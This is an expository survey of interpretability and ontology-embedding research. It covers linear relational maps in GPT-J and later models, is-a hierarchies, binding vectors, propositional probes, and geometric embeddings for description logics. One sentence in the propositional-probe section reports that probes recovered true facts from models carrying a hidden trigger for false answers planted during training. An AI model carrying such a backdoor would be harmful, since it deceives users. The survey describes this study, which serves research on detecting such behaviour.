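Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The language model GPT-J has an activation s for the name in a middle layer and a final activation o at the end of the prompt, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. The hypothesis is that for a single relation their combined effect is close to

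o ≈ βWs + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician, and β is a constant.

Hernandez and colleagues calculate W from the model itself. For each of eight subjects, they compute the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that describes how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The slopes and the output at that subject define a straight-line approximation, and averaging the eight approximations gives W and b. For example, suppose that s and o are single numbers and there are only two subjects. If the output is 3 with a slope of 2 at s = 1, and 7 with a slope of 4 at s = 2, the two lines are 2s + 1 and 4s − 1. Their average is 3s, so W = 3 and b = 0.

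In GPT-J, W has nearly 17 million entries. Eight subject-object pairs are far too few to estimate them by regression, but each Jacobian is already a complete matrix. The averaged slopes were too shallow, and β corrects this. With β = 2.25, the map gave the same next token as GPT-J for 59% of subjects on average, compared with 43% without the correction.

The researchers tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 subject–object pairs, mostly facts about people, companies and places. Only 76 pairs concern is-a, labeled "object superclass". The researchers used only facts that the model completes correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. It matched about 85% of the time for capital cities and a little over 40% for occupations. Adding a fixed offset to s, as in word analogies, did worse. Applying the map to the subject's initial vector also did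 worse, which suggests that the early layers add facts to the subject's activation before later ones read them out.

To test causation, they ran the map backwards to find the change in s that should switch the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". After such edits, the new object became the model's top prediction 81% of the time on average, using the best layer for each relation. Editing usually succeeded more often than reading, so a map can give a useful direction for editing s even when it can't predict the exact word.

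A map can also recover a fact that the model's output contradicts. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeats "Oslo". On nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-J's top prediction was correct 2% of the time, while the map's top prediction, read from the last mention of the subject, was correct 54%.

### Relations that resist a map

No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced GPT-J's answers for more than 6% of company CEOs, although GPT-J named dozens of them correctly. They note that the methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggest that there are too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly.

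Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They propose that the difference depends largely on how prominent the answer is in the subject's activation before the prompt mentions the relation. To measure this, they used slopes from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap, and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the linear map's success.

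The exceptions mostly depend on the number of possible answers. A map can do well at predicting a name's gender, even though a name isn't "known for" its gender, because it only has to choose between two answers. The father, mother and CEO relations, where nearly every subject has a different answer, did even worse than their prominence predicted. The measure can also make a relation's score too high because it counts only the first token. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University".

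This result would be discouraging for common-sense knowledge if it also applies there. People rarely mention that a dog has a nose, because everyone knows it, so "nose" may not be prominent in the activation for "dog". Rohweder and colleagues tested only named things such as countries and people, so common-sense knowledge remains untested.

The failure may also lie in the Jacobian method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) train a linear classifier instead. It uses only the activation for a sentence to predict the probabilities that the model would assign to a few answers if a question followed, such as whether the tense is past, present or future. For tense, the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical, was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. The classifier found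 linear structure that the Jacobian method missed, though the results varied with the layer and the wording of the question. However, choosing among three tenses is closer to detecting a concept than to naming a company's CEO. These methods also reproduce a model's answers whether or not they are true. For example, Llama often gave the wrong answer about whether a sentence was subjective, and the classifier could approximately recover those wrong answers.

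The form of the map also limits which statements it can represent. It gives one output vector per subject, but a relation can have several correct answers, since a dog has a nose, a tail and other parts. It also gives an output when the relation doesn't apply, so something else must determine whether a trumpet has a capital city. Its input comes from a middle layer and its output belongs to the last layer, so a program can't simply feed the output "canine" back into an is-a map to get "carnivore".

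A relation may have its own vector as well as a map. Wang (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, identified activations at the last token of a prompt that represent the relation but not the subject. Transplanting them into another prompt can change which relation the model completes.

### From a map to a direction for each object

*Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) makes concept vectors by inverting linear maps. Applying the inverse of the "located in country" map to the activation for "France" gives a direction for "located in France". This direction should have a high dot product with the activation for "Paris" and a low one with that for "Berlin". Description logic similarly builds a concept from a role, such as "located in country", and the thing at its other end, such as "France".

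A full inverse would amplify noise, because if W shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, the inverse magnifies any error along it a hundredfold. Chanin and colleagues therefore keep only the 192 strongest of 4,096 directions. They also take the object's activation from a layer before the last and average it over all the object's tokens, so "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights" no longer look the same.

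On Llama2-7b, the directions identified the right object with 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for a linear classifier trained on the same activations and 70% for plain averages. For the causal test, the researchers subtracted the old object's direction from the subject's activation and added the new one's. This succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the classifier and 55% for the averages. An edit counted as a success if the new object became more probable than the old one, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had required the new object to become the top prediction.

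Both measures assume that the model knows the fact, but a model can answer correctly without knowing it. For example, GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. The method also needs a training example for each object. Chanin and colleagues therefore excluded one-to-one relations such as capitals, because each object has only one example, which would have to be used for both training and testing.

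### Is-a and part-of hierarchies

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Ito and colleagues apply this method to whole hierarchies of locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. A typical chain runs from Tokyo to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. The location tree has nearly 28,000 places at its lowest level, while the tree of people has only 224 names. The data mix three relations that are separate in SUMO: Tokyo is a part of Japan, a panther is a kind of carnivore, and Babe Ruth is an instance of a baseball player.

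The researchers first keep only the links that a model gets right in a multiple-choice question. For each domain and level, they average the Jacobians for eight children to get a map from the child's activation to the parent's activation in a later layer. They use the inverse of this map to compute a direction for each parent. The predicted parent of "Tokyo" is the one whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation for "Tokyo". Because each level has its own map, the method compares "Japan" with "China" but not with "Asia".

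The maps are trained and tested on different branches of each tree. For locations, they are trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on places in Asia and Africa. A map therefore can't succeed by memorizing that Tokyo goes with Japan. The method still needs some prior knowledge of the hierarchy, because making the direction for "Japan" requires the model's activation for "Japan" in a prompt about a place known to be in Japan.

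On Llama 3.1 8B, the maps averaged 0.75 accuracy and 0.56 causal success across the five domains. A linear classifier reached 0.55 and 0.35, even though its training included some of the test data, and plain averages reached 0.40 and 0.16. Moving the activation equally far in a random direction almost never changed the answer as intended. The maps had the best accuracy in all 20 combinations of four models and five domains, and the best causal success in 18. Both exceptions were in Qwen3 14B.

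The next table compares two of the models on examples that all four models answered correctly. Each cell gives accuracy, then causal success.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

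For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the parent can be read correctly from the activations 80% of the time, but replacing its direction with that of another parent changes the model's answer as intended only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues interpret this to mean that the activations contain the information but the model hardly uses it in this form. Judged by accuracy alone, Qwen3 14B would appear to represent the taxonomy slightly better than Llama does.

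However, the low score depends a good deal on the prompt. The prompts for the main test list the possible parents as options, which may let the model reach its answer by a route that the edit doesn't affect. With prompts of the form "X is a Y", causal success on organisms rose from 0.57 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 14B, success rose even for directions from plain averages, from 0.15 to 0.54.

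It also depends on which parent replaces the old one. In a separate experiment with 50 organisms, Qwen3 14B switched to the new order 82% of the time when that order was in the same class, for example when the edit moved a panther from the carnivores to another order of mammals. When the new order belonged to a different class, such as birds, the model switched to it only 2% of the time. The class in its answers still changed in 80% of cases, so the answers no longer formed a consistent taxonomy.

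### What an edit does to higher ancestors

That experiment tests something an ontology would guarantee. If Tokyo were in France, it would also be in Western Europe and in Europe. Sakata and colleagues edit only the direct parent and then ask separately about each ancestor. If the edit replaces Japan with China, the region and continent should stay the same, and if it replaces Japan with France, both should change. These are the success rates for locations in Llama 3.1 8B:

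| What the new country should change | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| Country and region | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| Country, region and continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

A change counts as a success if the new label becomes more probable than the old one, and a label counts as kept if it remains the top choice. In one fully successful case, an edit changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, and its region and continent changed to Northern Africa and Africa.

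However, in the last row, the continent changed for 63% of places and the country for only 30%. So for at least 33% of places, the model favored the new continent but the old country, as if Tokyo were in both Europe and Japan. If the edit had changed the country and the model had then derived the continent from it, the continent would not have changed more often than the country. The direction for "part of France" probably contains much of "European", and this broad component may have more effect than the specific one. Sakata and colleagues say that their results do not show a consistent rewriting of the tree for individual items.

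Most failed edits had too little effect. In 86% of the cases where a label should have changed and didn't, the edit left the model's top answer unchanged.

The study also tested whether is-a has one map or many. SUMO uses the same `subclass` relation for animals, companies and ideas. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for all domains and levels had lower accuracy than separate maps (0.66 vs. 0.75) and lower causal success (0.36 vs. 0.56). The single map was at a slight disadvantage because its training data included links that the model gets wrong. Still, a map trained on one domain often predicted parents in another but lost most of its causal effect there. The model seems to have some general information about parents, but the directions that influence its answers are mostly specific to one domain.

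Sakata and colleagues report that the arrangement of concepts within a domain is nevertheless similar across domains, based on a measure of the shape of a cloud of points. The shapes of two hierarchical domains were 1.88 apart on average, compared with 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a baseline. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the vectors for the hierarchical domains had all gone through an inverted map, while those from ordinary texts were raw activations. The processing alone may have made the shapes more alike.

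### Why a sum cannot say who bit whom

A linear map works with one subject at a time. A sentence such as "dog bites man" has two participants, and a vector for the whole sentence must show which did what. Adding the word vectors can't do this. With dog = (2, 1), man = (1, 3) and bites = (0, 1), the sum is

(2, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 5)

and "man bites dog" gives (3, 5) too. No probe can recover the difference from the sum. This is the binding problem: a representation has to tie each thing to its place in a statement. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) traces it to the debates of the 1980s about whether neural networks could account for human thought.

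In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product. Each place in the statement gets a vector of its own, for example biter = (1, 0) and bitten = (0, 1). Instead of adding dog to biter, one multiplies every entry of the first by every entry of the second, which gives a small matrix. One then adds the matrices. Leaving out the verb, which would have its own place, the two sentences become

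```
dog bites man        man bites dog

   2  1                 1  2
   1  3                 3  1
```

The first column holds the biter and the second holds the bitten. To find out who was bitten in the first sentence, a program multiplies the matrix by (0, 1) and gets (1, 3), the vector for man. The answer is exact as long as the vectors for the places are perpendicular and have length 1.

The drawback is size. If each word and each place is represented by 512 numbers, a sentence needs 512 × 512 = 262,144. Placing that sentence inside another one, as in "Alice says that dog bites man", multiplies the size by 512 again, to 134 million.

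Circular convolution, which Tony Plate developed for this purpose in the 1990s, keeps the size constant. It combines two vectors of n numbers into a third of the same length:

(a ⊛ b)ₖ = a₀bₖ + a₁bₖ₋₁ + … + aₙ₋₁bₖ₋ₙ₊₁

where positions below 0 wrap around to the end. Let dog = (1, 0, 0), man = (0, 1, 0), biter = (1, 0, 0) and bitten = (0, 1, 0). Convolving a vector with biter leaves it unchanged, and convolving it with bitten shifts every number one place to the right. (It doesn't matter here that dog and biter have the same vector.) The sentences are then

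- dog bites man: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1)
- man bites dog: (0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 2, 0)

To find who was bitten in the first sentence, one shifts its vector back to the left, which gives (0, 1, 1). This has a dot product of 1 with man and 0 with dog, so the answer is man. The extra 1 in the last place is noise left over from the other participant. Such noise comes from keeping the vector's size constant, and a program removes it by picking the known word whose vector is closest to the result.

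Eric Crawford, Matthew Gingerich and Chris Eliasmith used this method to encode WordNet, in *Biologically Plausible, Human-Scale Knowledge Representation* (2016). Each synset has a vector of 512 numbers that adds up its links, each one a convolution of a relation and another synset. The vector for dog could begin

dog = is-a ⊛ canine + has-part ⊛ flag + …

Undoing the convolution with is-a gives a noisy version of canine. After the cleaning step, a program can look up canine's own vector and continue to carnivore. The researchers built the system from about 2.5 million simulated neurons and showed that it could decode the main relations among the more than 100,000 synsets in WordNet. It could also combine synsets into sentences, including nested ones.

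A rough calculation shows why 512 numbers are enough. With five links in one vector, the decoded result has a cosine of about 0.4 with the right synset, while the closest of more than 100,000 unrelated random vectors reaches only about 0.2. The margin shrinks as links are added, so the vector for a synset with hundreds of hyponyms couldn't hold links to them all.

This is the most complete encoding of one of the four ontologies in a neural network, but its designers built in the links. It shows that vectors can hold WordNet's relations, but not whether a network trained on text represents relations in a similar way. Like WordNet, the encoding has no variables or quantifiers.

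### Binding vectors in language models

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it doesn't have to add everything into one vector. The difficulty is matching these vectors up later. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

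They found that the model adds a kind of tag to each activation. In simplified form:

- Alice's token: Alice + t₁
- France's token: France + t₁
- Bob's token: Bob + t₂
- Thailand's token: Thailand + t₂

Names and countries have different versions of each tag, but a question about Bob still leads to the country with the matching tag. The researchers estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts, then swapped the tags on the two countries. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, because it gave each person the other's city. When the researchers swapped the tags on both the names and the countries, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

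This binding uses only addition, but it depends on keeping the tokens' activations separate. Adding all four activations gives Alice + France + Bob + Thailand + 2t₁ + 2t₂, and the result is the same if Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France. A grounding that averages activations over a whole text would therefore lose who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, but they also describe a question-answering task that relies on a different mechanism.

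### Reading out propositions

If tokens have tags, a program can use them to recover symbolic statements. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) does this for texts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Probes first detect which tokens stand for names and which for jobs. The method then compares these tokens within a "binding subspace", a set of directions in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". The output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist), which is close to SUMO's notation.

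Probes trained on simple English templates also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The decoded statements stayed correct even when the model answered incorrectly because of instructions meant to mislead it, a hidden trigger for false answers planted during training, or gender stereotypes about jobs. As in the example of the capital of England, the activations contained a fact that the output contradicted.

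Similarity is symmetric, but here the types of the two words determine their order. Greg is a name and nurse is a job, so WorksAs(nurse, Greg) makes no sense. But in "dog bites man", either one could be the biter, and knowing that the two tokens belong together doesn't determine which one is. The types must also determine the predicate. A name and a country may go together because the person lives there, was born there or wants to leave, and a probe would need more information to distinguish these relations.

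An older design can at least express such differences. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas wrote each candidate statement as a sentence, encoded it with the language model and trained a classifier to judge it against the activations for a text. For a text adventure game, the candidates included relations between two objects. But this approach needs a list of candidate statements, and the number of possible statements grows with the square of the number of objects.

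### Facts addressed by order of mention

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) bears on what the tags t₁ and t₂ stand for. It found that the activation at the end of a question points to a fact by that fact's position in the text. Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", a question about Bob produces an activation that points to the second fact, and the model then retrieves "pear" from the text.

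Zhou measured how this activation changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average, called an "ordinal vector", to the activation for a question about the first fact in a new list should make the model answer from the second. In lists of four facts with new names and foods, such vectors made the model answer from the intended fact in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts, the rates fell to 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%.

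The count refers to facts, not names. Carol is the third person named in "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the activation for a question about the second fact's subject was closer to the pattern for "second" than to the pattern for "third".

Zhou also tested sentences such as "Alice loves Bob", which come closest to "dog bites man". The activations depended on which fact the question was about and whether it asked who loves or who is loved. These two factors explained 82%, 65% and 70% of the variation between questions in the three models. So the activations encode who does what to whom, at least in short lists.

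The meaning of an address of this kind depends on the text, unlike that of an ontology symbol such as SUMO's `DomesticDog`, which means the same wherever it occurs. "Second fact" can refer to different facts in different texts. A program therefore has to find the address and then read the text there. It can't store a vector for "the dog bit the man" and look for it in other texts.

The addresses also become less distinct in longer texts. In Zhou's experiments, later addresses lay closer together and the first was the easiest to reach. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models supplement it with other mechanisms. Facts that change are also harder to read from activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used stories in which objects move between boxes, and trained a probe for each of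 100 objects. Even in Llama-3.1-70B, the final token's activation did not consistently contain the current contents of all the boxes. The information may still be spread over earlier tokens, but a program that reads only one vector will miss part of it.

These experiments cover very little of what an ontology contains. Feng and Steinhardt's main task has one relation and two people. Zhou tested transfer on six relations and mostly used lists of two to four facts. The propositional probes work in a closed world, where the researchers fix a finite list of predicates and properties in advance. ConceptNet, by contrast, has dozens of relations and millions of terms. Statements with three participants, such as "Alice gives Bob a book", are harder for linear maps, which have one input and one output. Binding could in principle handle them with a third slot, and Zhou's method for "Alice loves Bob"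 would be a natural way to test this.

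## Negation, quantifiers and rules: what richer ontology languages demand

The propositions that researchers have decoded from language models name particular things, as in "Greg is a nurse". A rule such as "Every dog has a nose" covers dogs that no text has mentioned and doesn't name any particular nose. SUMO and Cyc contain many rules of this kind, and some rules that use "not", "or" and "only".

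Logicians have studied what a vector space needs to satisfy such axioms. They start from the axioms and either construct a space by hand or write a training program that moves points and regions until the axioms hold. None of the spaces described below comes from the activations of a network trained on text or images, so they show what can be represented geometrically, but not whether any network has learned to represent it that way.

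### Five levels of language

The demands on the geometry grow with the language:

| Language | What it adds | Example axiom | What the geometry must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-a tree | links between named concepts | Every dog is a mammal | put one region inside another |
| EL | "and", "there is a" | Every dog has a nose | lead from every dog to some nose |
| ALC | "not", "or", "all" | Herbivores eat only things that are not animals | provide a region for "not", and check everything a herbivore eats |
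| First-order logic | any number of variables, relations among any number of things | Two different dogs with the same mother are siblings | keep track of several things at once |
| SUO-KIF, CycL | statements about statements, contexts | The owner believes that the dog is asleep | represent a statement without making it true |

EL and ALC are description logics. Their notation has no variables. It uses ⊑ for "is included in", ⊓ for "and", and ∃r.C for "has the relation r to some C", so the nose axiom is

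Dog ⊑ ∃hasPart.Nose

SUMO's version of this axiom has two variables and a nested formula, but it can be written in EL, and Cyc's `relationAllExists` is shorthand for the same pattern. So some rules in the two richest ontologies don't need a rich language. Reasoning in EL also takes little computation. *Ontology Embedding* (Chen, Mashkova and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 80 papers, reports that many real ontologies, including the medical ontology SNOMED CT, use an extension of EL.

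The herbivore axiom in ALC is Herbivore ⊑ ∀eats.¬Animal, where ¬ means "not" and ∀eats means "everything it eats". Still richer description logics can count, which is enough for SUMO's axiom that a nose has two nostrils. They remain decidable, meaning that a program can always find out whether a statement follows from the axioms. The sibling axiom goes further:

for all x, y and m: if m is the mother of x and of y, and x ≠ y, then x and y are siblings

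ALC can't express this because it has no variables to keep the two dogs apart.

SUO-KIF also allows statements inside statements. *Decoupling Formal and Natural Language Token Embeddings in Fine-Tuned Models* gives a formula for "The historian is not awake right now". It begins with `not`, which negates the whole claim that there is a historian who is awake at the present time. Within that claim, the relation `holdsDuring` connects the present time to the statement that this person is awake. The formula means that no historian is awake now, while the English sentence is about one historian. Moving `not` to just before `holdsDuring` would give "there is a historian who is not awake now", which is closer. The two formulas contain the same symbols, so a vector formed only by adding up the symbols' vectors couldn't distinguish them.

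CycL's microtheories can also contradict one another. One for Greek mythology can contain the assertion that the dog Cerberus has three heads, while one for zoology contains the rule that dogs have one. A single arrangement of regions can't satisfy both, so an embedding of Cyc would need a separate arrangement for each context, or a way of transforming one into another.

### Balls and boxes for EL

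In *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) compare nine methods that embed axioms or patterns of relations. One of the simplest is ELEm, from 2019, which represents each concept as a ball with a center and a radius. "Every dog is a mammal" holds if the dog ball lies inside the mammal ball. The training program measures how far an axiom is from holding by a loss. Leaving out some adjustments, this is

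loss = max(0, distance between the centers + radius of dog − radius of mammal)

If the centers are 3 apart, the dog ball has radius 1 and the mammal ball has radius 5, the loss is max(0, 3 + 1 − 5) = 0, and the axiom holds. If the mammal ball has a radius of only 3, the loss is 1, and training will enlarge that ball, shrink the dog ball or move the two closer together.

Balls represent "and" poorly, because the overlap of two balls is a lens shape, not a ball. The ELBE method instead uses boxes with sides parallel to the axes, because the overlap of two such boxes is always a box.

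Both methods represent a role as a fixed shift, like the offset in a word analogy. Suppose hasPart is the shift (10, 0). Then ∃hasPart.Nose contains every point that lands in the nose region when moved 10 units to the right. If dogs lie around (0, 0) and noses around (10, 0), the nose axiom can hold.

But dogs also have tails, so the same shift must take every dog into the tail region too. Each dog has only one landing point, so that point must be both a nose and a tail. If the ontology also has the axiom that nothing is both, no point can be a dog. Bourgaux and colleagues prove a version of this for individuals. If Rex has a nose and a tail as parts, and nothing is both, ELEm can satisfy the axioms only by making Rex an empty ball. An empty ball lies inside every region, so Rex then counts as an instance of every concept, including nose and tail.

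Giving each part its own shift, such as hasNose and hasTail, would not solve this problem in EmEL++, an extension of ELEm that allows axioms about roles. The ontology would also need axioms making hasNose and hasTail special cases of hasPart, and in EmEL++ one role can be a special case of another only if their shifts are equal. Both shifts would then equal the shift for hasPart, so the nose and the tail would still coincide.

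A shift also preserves size, so the nose region must be at least as large as the dog region. BoxEL solves this by letting a role stretch or shrink a box as well as move it. But it still sends each dog to a single point, so it doesn't separate the nose from the tail. The linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues extracted from language models have the same limitation, since they give one output per subject.

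Box²EL gives each role two boxes. For hasPart, one box holds wholes and the other holds parts, so noses and tails can occupy different places in the parts box. Each concept also has a "bump", a small shift that it applies to the things it is related to, which could in principle record which parts belong to which wholes. But Bourgaux and colleagues point out that the training loss reaches zero only if every bump is zero. Suppose the ontology contains the axioms "every dog has a nose" and "every car has a wheel". With zero bumps, dogs and cars both lie in the wholes box, and noses and wheels both lie in the parts box, so the embedding also satisfies "every dog has a wheel".

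### Why "not" does not fit into a disc

Suppose dogs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are not dogs, but their midpoint, (0, 0), is. The region outside the disc, which contains everything that is not a dog, is therefore not convex. The same is true of the region outside a ball in higher dimensions.

A half-space is an exception, because its complement is also a half-space. A concept that requires a single attribute can thus have a convex negation. When a concept requires two attributes, such as flying and hunting, its negation is again not convex. If flying things have x ≥ 0 and hunting things have y ≥ 0, then something at (−1, 3) doesn't fly and something at (3, −1) doesn't hunt, but something at their midpoint, (1, 1), does both.

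This is a problem for convex regions, not for geometric representations in general. A program can easily store "everything outside this disc" and test whether a point belongs to it. But that region is a different kind of shape from the disc, and checking whether one region contains another gets harder as formulas nest. Convex regions are also easier to fit with standard optimization methods, which is one reason researchers want to keep them.

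Boxes can represent some uses of "not", such as "No dog is a cat", which needs only two regions that don't overlap. The difficult uses are those in the condition of a rule, as Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter explain in *Cone Semantics for Logics with Negation*. "Every animal that is not a vertebrate is an invertebrate" is equivalent to "every animal is a vertebrate or an invertebrate", so it also requires "or", which convex regions handle badly too.

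Convexity causes a similar problem for relations. Some methods represent a relation as a convex region of pairs, where (a, b) is the vector for a followed by the vector for b. Suppose Rex and Fido bite each other, each licks only himself, and the axiom is that no dog licks what it bites. If Rex is at 0 and Fido is at 1, the biting pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the licking pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both sets have the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so any convex region for biting overlaps any convex region for licking, which violates the axiom. This argument, from 2018 work by Víctor Gutiérrez-Basulto and Steven Schockaert, holds for any positions of the dogs and any number of dimensions. One solution is to apply the axiom only to pairs of named dogs, since no dog is at 0.5.

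### Cones for ALC

Özçep and colleagues keep convexity by changing what "not" means. They represent concepts as cones, which are convex regions that extend outward from the origin without end, and they define the negation of a cone X as its polar cone:

X° = all v such that v · w ≤ 0 for every w in X

The polar cone of X contains the vectors at least 90 degrees away from everything in X. Something is therefore not a dog if its cosine similarity with every dog is zero or negative. This would not work on raw activations from a model such as GPT-2, because they point in such similar directions that hardly any would count as the negation of another.

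They use only cones whose sides follow the axes. Each coordinate of such a cone is unrestricted, at least 0, at most 0, or exactly 0, which makes the logic easy to calculate. Here is an example with two concepts, adapted from one of theirs:

| Concept | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| pet | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 |
| canine | ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 |
| not canine | ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 |
| pet and canine | 0 | ≥ 0 |
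| pet and not canine | ≥ 0 | 0 |
| pet or canine | any | ≥ 0 |

"Not" swaps ≥ with ≤ and "any" with 0. "And" is the overlap of two cones, and "or" is the smallest cone that contains both. A cat could be at (1, 0), which is in both "pet" and "not canine". The point (1, 2) is in "pet" but in neither "canine" nor "not canine". In ordinary logic every animal is either canine or not canine, so a point here represents what is known about an animal, and (1, 2) represents a pet of unknown species.

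Treating points as states of knowledge also helps with "or". The extra points in a convex region for "cold or hot", which would be a mistake if points were temperatures, can then represent water that is cold or hot, without specifying which. The two-dimensional example has no such points for "pet or canine", because every point with a second coordinate of at least 0 lies in one of the two cones. Özçep and colleagues solve this by doubling each coordinate. Pets then have (≥ 0, ≥ 0, ≥ 0, ≥ 0) and canines have (≤ 0, ≤ 0, ≥ 0, ≥ 0). The point (1, −1, 1, 1) belongs to "pet or canine" but to neither "pet" nor "canine".

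The cones have to follow the axes because arbitrary cones can break the distributive law of logic. Suppose cats are the ray at 0 degrees, dogs the ray at 90 degrees and strays the ray at 45 degrees. "Cat or dog" is the whole quarter-plane between the cat and dog rays, so it includes all strays. But no stray lies on the cat ray or the dog ray. "Stray and (cat or dog)" therefore contains every stray, while "(stray and cat) or (stray and dog)" contains none, although the two should be equivalent. In *Embedding Ontologies in the Description Logic ALC by Axis-Aligned Cones*, Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter (2023) prove that any system of cones that obeys this law can be converted into one that follows the axes, without adding dimensions.

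This approach needs many dimensions. Each half-axis represents one complete description, such as "pet and not canine", and n dimensions have 2n half-axes. With k unrelated concepts, there are 2^k complete descriptions. A typical language model's 4,096 dimensions have 8,192 (2^13) half-axes, enough for only 13 unrelated concepts. Axioms reduce the number of descriptions. If WordNet were a tree whose siblings excluded each other, it would have roughly one description per synset and need about 60,000 dimensions.

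### Nested quantifiers

Roles make the count far worse. Özçep and colleagues define ∀R.C as the smallest cone of the kind they use that contains every point whose R-partners all lie in C. They then define "there is a" using "all" and "not". For example, a dog has a nose if not all its parts are non-noses. The earlier paper treats a role as a set of pairs of points with no geometric shape of its own, while the later paper represents it as a matrix.

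Quantifiers can also nest without limit. In an example that Özçep and colleagues take from the description logic literature, Narcissus is vain and loves himself, so he loves someone vain, loves someone who loves someone vain, and so on. Each description added with "and" narrows the combination further, so there is never a narrowest one to place on an axis. The earlier paper therefore proves its result only for formulas up to a fixed depth of nesting.

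Even a few levels of quantifiers can require an enormous number of dimensions. For example, an ontology might have one concept, "vain", one role, "loves", and no axioms. Without quantifiers, there are two kinds of people, vain and not vain. With one level of quantifiers, a complete description must also specify which of these two kinds a person loves. There are four possibilities (both, neither or either one), so there are 2 × 4 = 8 kinds. A second level gives 2 × 2^8 = 512 kinds, and a third gives 2 × 2^512. A space that kept all the third-level kinds apart would need 2^512 dimensions, or about 10^154. The theorem guarantees that a suitable space exists, but that space may be impossible to use.

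In *Lattice-Based ALC Ontology Embeddings with Saturation*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2023) embed ALC ontologies without polar cones. They collect the concepts that appear in an ontology's axioms, including compound ones such as "not dog", and connect them by is-a links that follow from logic. For example, they link "dog and not dog" to the empty concept. They then train one vector per concept so that a narrower concept's vector is no larger than a broader one's in any coordinate. Unlike polar cones, this method has no general operation for "not", because "not dog" gets its own trained vector.

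Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf prove that the vectors respect every link if the loss reaches zero, but this does not guarantee that they preserve "and". For example, if canine is (2, 4), domestic is (4, 2), and "canine and domestic" is (1, 1), all the links hold. But if poodle is at (2, 1), it is below both canine and domestic without being below "canine and domestic". The embedding would then represent poodles as canine and as domestic, but not as both.

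### Grades of faithfulness

These examples show that an embedding can satisfy every axiom and still be a poor copy of the ontology. Bourgaux and colleagues distinguish several ways of measuring this:

- A method is sound if it can satisfy only consistent ontologies.
- It is complete if it can satisfy every consistent ontology.
- An embedding is closed under entailment if everything that follows from the ontology holds in it.
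- It is weakly faithful if everything that holds in it is consistent with the ontology.
- It is strongly faithful if everything that holds in it follows from the ontology.

An embedding that is both closed under entailment and strongly faithful matches the ontology exactly. Suppose an ontology's only axioms are that dogs are mammals and cats are mammals, and an embedding puts the dog region inside the cat region. The embedding is not strongly faithful, because the axioms don't entail that every dog is a cat, but it may still be weakly faithful, because they don't rule that out. The embedding that turned Rex into an empty ball is not even weakly faithful, because it makes Rex both a nose and a tail, which the ontology rules out.

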